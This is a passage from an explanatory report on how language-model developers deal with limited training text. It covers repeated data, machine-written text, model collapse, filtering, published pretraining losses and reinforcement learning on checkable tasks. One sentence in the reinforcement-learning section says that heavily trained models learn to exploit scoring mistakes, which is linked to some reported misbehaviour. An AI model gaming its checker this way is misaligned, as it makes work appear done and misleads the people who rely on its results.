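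In a separate test with 1 billion distinct tokens, the value of repeated tokens after four passes fell from 0.81 to 0.59 of that of new ones as the model grew from 59 million to 1 billion parameters. This is compatible with a difference of only 0.5 percent in loss, because loss falls so slowly with more data that a small difference in loss corresponds to a lot of text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the 8.7-billion-parameter model would have reached a loss 0.5 percent higher with just under 150 billion new tokens, so its repeated tokens were each worth a little less than 0.8 of a new one.

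The best number of passes depends on how much distinct text there is for each parameter. For a fixed amount of text, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it barely changed when the text grew in proportion to the model. Training on one portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next gave a much higher loss than spreading the repeats out.

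### Repetition in a current model

Developers still repeat their best text and leave some of the rest unused, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) breaks down the text behind a model with 35 billion active parameters:

| Source | Distinct tokens available | Tokens processed | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 2.17 |
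| Mathematics | 0.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 2.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.53 |
| General web text | 8.1 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 0.06 |
| Total | 29.2 trillion | 30.0 trillion | 1.03 |

The model saw much of the text several times and at least 12 trillion tokens not at all, even though the overall average was 1.03 passes. Adding the smaller of the two token counts in each row gives a dataset size of at most 16.9 trillion distinct tokens, a little over half of the 30 trillion tokens that the model processed.

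Microsoft had more general text than it wanted, but it was short of mathematics and good code. It made at most eight passes over any single dataset. Chai and Xiong found that text repeated this many times keeps about half its value or more, provided that the model trains on enough tokens per parameter.

### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used only 200 million tokens of web text so that they could train far beyond what is normally efficient. With standard settings, adding parameters or passes over the text eventually raised the loss, and the lowest loss they reached was 3.75.

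The remedy was regularisation, the general name for methods that discourage memorising. They used weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update. For their largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as the models grew, following

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would reach 3.43.

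Ensembles, which average the predictions of models trained separately on the same text, did better. Each model starts from different random parameters and trains on the text in a different order, so the models may learn different patterns. Increasing both the number and the size of the models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that limit, and 2.29 times as much to match the limit for a single well-regularised model. Both figures are extrapolations to infinite compute. The best ensemble the researchers trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard method does with 3.75 times as much text. The standard method already included the best number of passes over the text, so these gains are in addition to those from ordinary repetition.

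A fivefold gain would delay the exhaustion of text by almost two years if datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, but the method needs too much computation for the largest datasets. At about 16 passes for each member, training the five-member ensemble took roughly 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 11,000 times the amount the Chinchilla rule gives for 200 million tokens. At the same multiple, training on 36 trillion tokens would take 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 90 times as much as the training run that would use up the stock of text under the 2024 forecast. Stronger weight decay, by contrast, adds almost no computation to each pass.

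The method also worked on a more practical task, training an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. The comparison gives the ensemble an advantage because the single model used the original training settings. Processing fewer tokens per update had alone raised the score for training on 4 billion tokens by nearly 4 points.

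### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, while a standard language model predicts the next token. The training software hides different tokens on every pass, so the model gets new problems to solve even when the text is repeated.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares diffusion models with standard models, technically called autoregressive, on repeated text. Standard models do better near the amount of compute that the Chinchilla rule recommends. As training continues on the same text, they begin to overfit, and diffusion models overtake them. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same crossover in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. In their largest test, they trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion distinct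 tokens of Python code, with a budget of about 1.5 trillion training tokens, or some 150 passes. The diffusion model overtook a standard model trained with matched settings.

They also trained a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model on only 1 billion distinct tokens. It scored over 33 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. The score is striking for so little text, but still low.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) disputes the cause, attributing most of the gain to the hiding of tokens, which acts as a form of regularisation. In its experiments, standard models did as well or better once they had weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network or its input during training. Ni and colleagues had found that adding noise to standard models helped but did not close the gap. The regularisation explanation fits the evidence that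 ordinary weight decay is far too weak for repeated text, which makes a standard model with ordinary settings a poor baseline. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026), though sympathetic to diffusion, also notes that no one has shown diffusion to be the best approach when data is scarce.

Even if the advantage is real, it appears only after many passes, so a developer that repeats its text two to five times has little reason to switch.

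### How models write training text

Developers make machine-written text in several ways. In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document, for example by turning a web page into questions and answers. The facts come from the document, so a small, cheap model can do the work. In textbook-style generation, a model writes lessons, stories or exercises from its own knowledge. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that rephrasing gives better coverage and variety at a lower cost.

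Distillation means training a new model on the output of a stronger one, usually to pass on its abilities. It can overlap with the other methods, since a strong model may do the rewriting. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) classifies its data by origin. Its "semi-synthetic" text includes augmented web pages and new solutions to existing problems, while its "fully synthetic" text consists of problems and solutions that a model wrote from scratch.

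Moonshot tested rephrasing against repetition while developing Kimi K2, the model it later extended into Kimi K2.5. The developers trained an early version on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the results:

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
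| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

If the rewritten versions were about as long as the original, the model processed the same number of tokens each time, and the dataset in the last row would count as ten times the size of the others. Yet a single rewriting produced 70 percent of the total gain, so the style or clarity of the new text may matter more than having many versions. The test covers one kind of knowledge and one model. For the final training run, the developers rewrote each collection at most twice.

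Rewriting can introduce errors. Moonshot's software splits long documents into sections, rewrites them in order with the earlier text as context, and checks that the new text keeps the original meaning. *Kimi K2* lists factual accuracy and invented content among the problems that remain when developers use the method on a larger scale.

### How much of it developers use

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes one of the largest disclosed uses of machine-written training text, about 10 trillion tokens. Most models in the family trained on 22 trillion tokens, so the machine-written share would be about 45 percent.

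In the mathematical part, 250 million problems yielded about 3.3 trillion tokens of machine-written text, or about 13,000 per problem. Software had generated more than 80 percent of the problems from templates. Two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, wrote solutions totaling 1.2 trillion tokens. The OpenAI model then rewrote the Qwen solutions as study guides (566 billion tokens) and dialogues (1.5 trillion).

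The main risk at this scale is that the generated text will be repetitive. The developers varied the prompts by combining independent features, such as the concept to use in a programming task. They also compressed samples of the output, since repetitive text compresses more, and found that the samples compressed about as much as natural text.

They did not check most of the solutions, arguing that discarding one with a wrong final answer would waste thousands of tokens of valid steps. This argument is reasonable for scattered mistakes but weaker for mistakes that the solving model makes consistently, because the new model would see the same error many times.

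Disclosure varies among other developers:

| Model | Training tokens | Machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 30 trillion | none in pretraining |
| K2-Horizon, most sizes | 22 trillion | about 10 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | over 8 trillion in a 20-trillion-token collection |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | some, amount undisclosed |
| A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | some, amount undisclosed |

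The figures for Trinity Large come from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). These figures describe the whole collection, so the machine-written share of the 17 trillion tokens that the model processed may differ from 40 percent. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the model's developers generated new text with stronger open models as well as their own.

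Some developers also train on the same machine-written text. Nvidia publishes a large pretraining collection called Nemotron, which includes rewritten web pages and generated questions and answers. According to *Motif 3* (2026), this collection supplied about 70 percent of the Motif 3 model's 12.5 trillion tokens. A.X K2 uses parts of it too. Adding up the dataset sizes of different models would therefore count some text several times.

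Microsoft chose to avoid machine-written text in pretraining and tried to remove it from the pages it collected. It argues that a model that imitates other models is harder to steer and less robust in later training. In Microsoft's tests, its model was among the strongest of similar size on science and coding tasks. A developer with enough good human text can thus do without machine-written text in pretraining, at least for a run of 30 trillion tokens.

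### Controlled comparisons

No one can tell from a finished model how much its machine-written text helped, because its developers changed many other things too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested the effect separately with more than 1,000 models. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. When the data budget was large, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone.

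The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30 percent, though it varied with model size and the amount of data. Rephrasing with a model larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably improve the results, which supports using small models for the task. This may not apply to writing mathematical solutions, because a weak model may be unable to solve the problem.

The 45 percent in *K2-Horizon* is above this recommended share, but much of that text is worked solutions and programming tasks, which the comparison did not cover. Machine-written text can help most where human examples are scarce. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that adding machine-written legal data raised a smaller model's average accuracy on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7 percent. This gain is specific to law and does not show that ten trillion tokens of general text would help as much.

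### The argument that models will collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned in 2023, and again in *Nature* in 2024, that models trained on the output of earlier models would get steadily worse, which they called model collapse. In the basic case, the first model is trained on human text and generates a dataset. The second model is trained only on that dataset and generates another, and so on.

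Every dataset is a limited sample, so it misses some rare cases by chance, and later models cannot recover them. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes model collapse to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

Suppose that one document in a collection of 1,000 mentions a certain fact. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the fact. The chance that none of them does is

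(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37 percent

Suppose each model is trained on text written by the previous one, and a rare fact appears on average in one document of that text. If no document happens to mention the fact, the next model cannot learn it or pass it on. If two documents mention it, the next model will tend to produce it twice as often. Repeating the process gives a 73 percent chance that the fact has disappeared after five generations and 84 percent after ten. Common facts survive much longer, so the text becomes less varied before it becomes obviously wrong.

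The usual reply is that developers keep the human text. If the original 1,000 documents stay in the collection, the fact cannot disappear from it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that adding each model generation's output to the existing data prevents collapse rather than just slowing it.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each model estimates an average from its data, and let the first model's error variance (its average squared error) be 1. If every generation replaces the data with an equally large new sample, each sample adds another 1, so the variance after k generations is k. If the samples accumulate, the newest makes up only 1/k of the data. Its random error has 1/k of the effect on the estimate, and so adds only 1/k² to the variance:

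1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

| Generation | Variance if data is replaced | Variance if data accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) examines how widely this limit applies. In this example, the variance is lowest in the first generation, so the machine-written data does not improve the estimate, and accumulation only keeps the damage small. To help, machine-written text has to contribute something more, such as clearer presentation, the knowledge of a stronger model or a selection of the better outputs.

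### Why researchers still disagree about collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that model collapse generally persists when real and machine-written data are mixed, unless the machine-written share shrinks towards zero. It also finds that the collapse is generally worse in larger models when the two kinds of data differ significantly.

The two sides compare different things. The experiments in *Strong Model Collapse* hold the total amount of data fixed, so every machine-written example replaces a real one. A developer with plenty of human text should take that result seriously, but one that has run out can only add machine-written text, repeat the text it has, or stop training. *Position* (2025), which criticises the more alarming claims, adds that a fixed share of real data is sufficient to prevent collapse but not necessary. When data accumulates, the real share can fall towards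 zero without the model collapsing.

Current practice is closest to accumulation. Developers keep their old human text, collect some more, and add filtered machine-written text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies a similar setting in which new real data arrives in every round. It finds that mixing in machine-written data can work, but that performance declines once the amount passes a threshold. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model, collapse is unavoidable when machine-written data replaces all the real data. It also finds that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the result qualitatively.

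Kim and colleagues had a language model with 300 million parameters generate text, mixed this with the original human text, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model did better than the one that had written the text. The researchers suggest that the process works like an ensemble, because the new model combines what the old one learned with what it learns itself.

This experiment and the comparison of over 1,000 models each cover only one round. In the comparison, rephrased text caused no deterioration, but mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. The difference makes sense because a rewritten page stays tied to a human document, while generated lessons depend on what the model already knows. In practice, development now runs over several rounds. The models that wrote text for K2-Horizon had probably also learned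 from some machine-written text, and new web pages mix human and machine writing without labels. The theory suggests that this is manageable while the human text stays in the data, but no experiment has yet followed large language models through many such rounds.

### Filtering

Filtering removes text that a developer expects to be of little use. It lowers the count of data points and can still improve the model. The K2-Horizon developers rated 6.75 trillion tokens of web text with three classifiers, programs that score each document for quality. The highest of the three scores decided a document's tier, so it needed a good score from only one of them:

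| Tier | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High | 980 billion | 15% |
| Medium-high | 915 billion | 14% |
| Medium | 3,278 billion | 49% |
| Medium-low | 1,141 billion | 17% |
| Low | 440 billion | 7% |

The top two tiers contain 28 percent of the tokens. This is within the 10 to 40 percent range that the 2024 forecast treated as usable, although the developers removed duplicates and the worst pages before rating the rest.

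A strict filter usually means more repetition. Training for 6.75 trillion tokens on the top two tiers alone would take about 3.6 passes over 1.9 trillion tokens. Under the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, this is equivalent to training on 6.4 trillion new tokens of the same quality, a loss of 6 percent. If each repeated token is worth 0.7 new tokens, which is in the middle of the range that Chai and Xiong measured after four passes, the equivalent is 5.3 trillion, a loss of 22 percent. The filter improves training if the better text makes up for that loss. On a chart of dataset sizes, the filtered dataset would be less than a third as large as one with 6.75 trillion unique tokens.

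*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes training a model with several passes over the best and the machine-written parts of the Nemotron web collection, rather than using any of its large medium-quality part.

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues tested filtering when text is limited. Starting with 178 billion tokens, they kept the quarter that a model trained on Wikipedia could predict best and trained on it for nearly two passes. This improved results on language tasks. Removing passages that overlapped with others left 21 billion tokens, and repeating these four times brought no improvement. Microsoft, however, consistently found that removing duplicates helped. One likely reason is that Muennighoff and colleagues had to replace the duplicates with more passes over the same text, while Microsoft could use different text. Relaxing the filters is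 therefore an option mainly for developers whose collection is already fairly clean. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that code could replace up to half of the text without harming performance on language tasks.

Which text works best also depends on the size of the training run. Microsoft trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, one with extra scientific text and the other with more code. The first was better at predicting scientific text early in training, as small experiments had suggested, but the second overtook it about halfway through. Microsoft suspects the cause was two scientific sources with many near-duplicates and little variety, which made up 11.8 percent of the first mixture and 0.3 percent of the second. *K2-Horizon* predicted that the best of three mixtures for models with 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst at 32 billion.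 A filter that developers choose with small experiments may therefore remove variety that a larger model needs.

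## 2024 to 2026: whether data limits the leading systems

Training can continue on repeated and machine-written text after new human text runs short, but researchers disagree about whether a shortage has already held back the best models. Some think that pretraining reached its limit around 2024. Others expect electricity and chips to run short before data does. A third group thinks the shortage has moved from web pages to expert work, practice tasks and physical experience. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements that help to test these views.

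### Sutskever's "peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's developers and a co-founder of OpenAI, argued at a machine learning conference in December 2024 that pretraining "as we know it" would end. According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he said that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but that data does not, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* notes that data, unlike oil, can be copied. The comparison still partly holds, because the experiments on repetition found that a text becomes less useful to a model after several passes.

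Sutskever had also told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall* treats this as a major concession because Sutskever was perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling. The claim about a plateau differs from the one about the internet, because results can level off when a developer runs out of text, but also when a large training run goes wrong or the developer spends its money elsewhere.

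### Power, chips and data in 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
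| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency is the delay caused by steps that chips must do one after another. A model processes text in batches, and each batch must pass through the network's layers in order, so a training run takes at least the time for one batch multiplied by the number of batches.

For power, Epoch AI started from the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained on a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. If compute grows fourfold a year, the largest run of 2030 will take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that, and training runs to last three times as long:

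27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW

That is about 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States together used a little over 20 at the time. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. In April 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, it projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, and that power was the most likely of these to run short.

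Data has by far the widest range in the table, a factor of more than 3,000, and its lower end is below 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI therefore did not rule out that data would bind first. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of that size needs

√(2 × 10²⁹ / 0.3) ≈ 820 trillion tokens

or well over twice the estimated stock of text. Epoch AI expected pictures to fill much of the gap. It estimated that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and assumed that future models would turn each image or second into 22 tokens, which adds roughly 400 trillion. Chameleon-34B, a model of that time that handled both text and images, used 1,024 tokens per image. At that rate the same pictures would come to about 20,000 trillion tokens without containing any more information. It is also uncertain whether pictures can replace text. Epoch AI found little research on how much a model's language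 improves when it learns from other kinds of data.

The ranking also depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, because the compute that a given dataset can support is inversely proportional to it. Epoch AI's figures for data roughly follow the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, but recent open models use about 400 per active parameter. At that ratio, the range for data falls by a factor of 20, to between 3 × 10²⁷ and 10³¹ FLOP. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1.7 × 10²⁹, so data would run short at about the same point as power. A developer could get around this by training a larger model on fewer tokens per parameter, but that model would cost more to run, so a shortage of data might first appear as higher running costs.

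Moving numbers between and within chips may limit scaling sooner than any of these constraints. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that it starts to hold back training runs larger than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Bigger batches could raise that limit.

Growth in computing may also be slowing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the largest training runs grow no faster than that, they need only √2.6 ≈ 1.6 times as much text each year under the Chinchilla rule.

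### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Developers had long kept the pretraining losses of their leading models secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its own, going back to GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as teaching a model to compress data, and proposes that developers compare their models by loss and use it in shared safety standards. Every model in the record predicted the same held-out text, which came from OpenAI's own code. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two companies' figures, gives several of the exact values:

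| Model | Year | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | 2026 | 0.732 |

GPT-4o's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra's as a choice among 2.1 (e raised to the power of each loss). These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's 1.97 partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

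Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Sutskever's remark about a plateau therefore matched OpenAI's results at the time. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the speed-up is 4 to 10 times.

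Scaling laws predict that improvement slows when compute grows at a steady rate. If compute grows 4.4-fold a year and the developer follows the Chinchilla rule, the corrected formula predicts that each year's fall in loss is about 23 percent smaller than the last. Unless the measurements are misleading, the acceleration at OpenAI must have come from something other than steady growth in compute.

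The published figures could be misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out data, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that. A tokenizer that cuts the same code into fewer, longer pieces raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the code equally well. An uncorrected change would therefore hide some of the progress made by 2024, but it could not explain the fall in 2026.

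A more serious problem is that the test uses only code. A developer can lower its loss on code by training on more code, without improving the model as much in other areas. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, lists the share of code in training data among the things developers are still working out. METR also found no comparable acceleration in a broader index of capabilities, according to 机器之心.

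Figures published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, suggest that the acceleration is real but may be smaller elsewhere. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279, or by 0.018 a year. From Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to an unreleased model in November, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or by 0.043 a year. That is about 2.4 times as fast, but the ratio is probably too high because the second period compares a released model with one that Anthropic had not yet released. The loss levels can't be compared with OpenAI's because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

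With two companies reporting faster progress on different test data, it is hard to maintain that pretraining has stalled.

### How much of the improvement came from data

OpenAI's loss record does not include dataset sizes or, as Raschka notes, training compute. Readers cannot infer these from the loss alone, because different changes can lower it by the same amount. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer starting from Chinchilla could lower the loss by 0.05 by using about 20 times as much text or about 16 times as many parameters. A better training algorithm or cleaner text could have the same effect without more text or parameters.

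One explanation for the acceleration is that OpenAI was catching up after a bad period. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. According to gw, the company fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that it had been unable to use well. Outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs last three to four months, so one or more larger runs could have followed by the autumn. If this explanation is right, much of the fall in loss was a one-time gain, and progress should slow once the backlog is gone. gw presents it as the explanation that others have to improve on, not as established fact.

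At Anthropic, better algorithms seem to have mattered more than larger training runs. 机器之心 reports Sam McCandlish, another of the company's co-founders, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. At fourfold growth a year from Llama 3.1, the largest runs would have reached about 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. Kaplan attributes the difference to rapid progress in algorithms, which he says has made a model's loss a better indicator of its ability than its training compute.

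The figure for compute also gives a rough idea of how much text these models could have used:

| Tokens per active parameter | Most tokens that 10²⁶ FLOP can process |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18 trillion |
| 400 | 82 trillion |
| 5,400 | 300 trillion |

A training run of this size could use the whole estimated stock of text only if the model had about 56 billion active parameters and an extremely high ratio of tokens to parameters. Most Claude models more likely processed no more than several tens of trillions of tokens, similar to the largest datasets other developers have disclosed. The improvement in loss therefore does not require an undisclosed dataset many times larger than the known ones.

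This counts against the claim that a shortage of data has stopped progress, but Sutskever's premise that the stock of human text is finite still holds. Developers may be putting so much effort into algorithms partly because they cannot easily get more good text.

### Practice tasks as a source of data

Some of the largest gains of 2024 and 2025 came after pretraining. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have equal losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

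Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, the method behind the Atari and Go programs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the second stage of training, in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in this stage.

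In a common version of the method, the model receives a task, such as a mathematics problem, and writes several attempts at it. A checker scores each one. For mathematics it may compare the final answer with the known solution, and for programming it may run the code against a set of tests. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = score − average score for the task

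If two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1, the average score is 0.25. The right attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The algorithm then trains the model on its own writing, making the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

A task is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. When all the attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the model has a probability p of success on each of k independent attempts, the chance of this is

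pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

With eight attempts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is under 1 percent for a task the model solves half the time, 43 percent for one it solves 90 percent of the time, and 92 percent for one it solves either 99 percent or 1 percent of the time. A developer therefore has to keep finding harder tasks as its model improves, but not so hard that the model nearly always fails.

This is the basis for the view that the data shortage has shifted to tasks and checkers. Someone has to produce these, while attempts take only computing time. Many tasks also need an environment, a piece of software in which the model can act, such as a copy of a programming project with its tests. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of these environments. Quality matters as much as quantity, because a model under heavy training will learn to exploit a mistake in the scoring. Kaplan suspects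 that this causes some of the misbehaviour developers have recently reported.

Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that developers could use computing power to generate training data for tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. It estimated that this might roughly double the compute needed for a model, and left such data out of its 2030 estimate because the evidence was mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) fits this idea. It found a clear speed-up on three of four measures, with scores rising two to three times as fast among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Those three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, although Epoch AI had little early data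 for it. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole speed-up, because several other things changed when reasoning models appeared, including the amount of computing they use to answer a question.

A comparison of open models gives a rough idea of how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that models with the same pretraining loss still improve 52 percent as fast as the best open models do, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading closed models are similar, a complete halt in pretraining progress would cut the overall rate of improvement by about half. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the effect could be smaller still. They consider it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing pretrained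 model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, there would be little reason to think a shortage of web text limits AI, but nobody has yet tested this forecast.

### Task, attempt or token

Reinforcement learning brings the counting problem of games to language models. Suppose that a developer has 100,000 tasks, goes through them five times and has the model make 16 attempts each time. If an attempt has 20 rounds of acting and reading the result, and 10,000 tokens in total, the dataset size could be any of these:

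| Unit | Data points |
|---|---|
| Task | 100,000 |
| Attempt | 8 million |
| Round of acting and reading the result | 160 million |
| Token | 80 billion |

The largest count is 800,000 times the smallest. The rule that each data point counts once doesn't determine which count to use, because repeating the tasks adds no distinct tasks but produces new attempts, which all count as distinct.

Epoch AI counts data for games in timesteps. For a language model writing an answer, a timestep could be a single token, since each token is an action. For a model working as an agent, it could be a whole round of running commands and reading the results. Another possible rule is to count the smallest piece of data that receives a score. That is a token in pretraining, but usually a whole attempt in this kind of reinforcement learning, because the checker gives one score to thousands of tokens.

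Counts of tasks, attempts and moves can differ greatly. AlphaGo Zero had one task, winning at Go from an empty board, but made 4.9 million attempts and about a billion moves. It could keep learning from that task because it played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. A mathematics problem has no such opponent, so a model eventually learns all it can from the problem.

No single unit answers every question about this data. The number of tasks is closest to what may be scarce, while the number of tokens is closest to the cost. To learn from a token in an attempt, the model has to write it, which takes about 2 operations per parameter, and then train on it, which takes about 6. If reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining on D tokens, the number of tokens in the attempts (T) would follow from

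8 × N × T = 6 × N × D

so T = 0.75 × D. For a model that pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, that would be 27 trillion tokens of attempts. By one outside estimate, xAI's Grok 4 nearly reached this balance between the two stages in 2025. Counting the tokens would then almost double the model's dataset size, while counting the tasks would leave it practically unchanged. The published token counts for language models cover pretraining, so a chart of them leaves out this growing part of training altogether.

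### Robotics and hours of experience

Robotics has never had an equivalent of web text. A robot needs to learn which movements lead to which results, and few people had recorded this before researchers began to build datasets. The most direct way to collect this data is teleoperation, where a person steers the robot by remote control while software records its movements and camera images. This is slow and requires a robot for every recording. Researchers usually measure these datasets in hours.

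People using their own hands can produce recordings much faster. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) cites press reports of collections with 270,000 to more than 500,000 hours from gloves and other wearable devices. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) mentions a company that reports using over a million hours of human video.

An hour of video can be of little use in training a robot, however. In one comparison that Pei describes, 10,000 hours of data from gloves gave better results than 2 million hours of web video after the same further training. The glove data recorded movements closer to those the robot had to make. Another study in the survey found that loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the hours of human data, the same pattern that Sun and colleagues had found for images.

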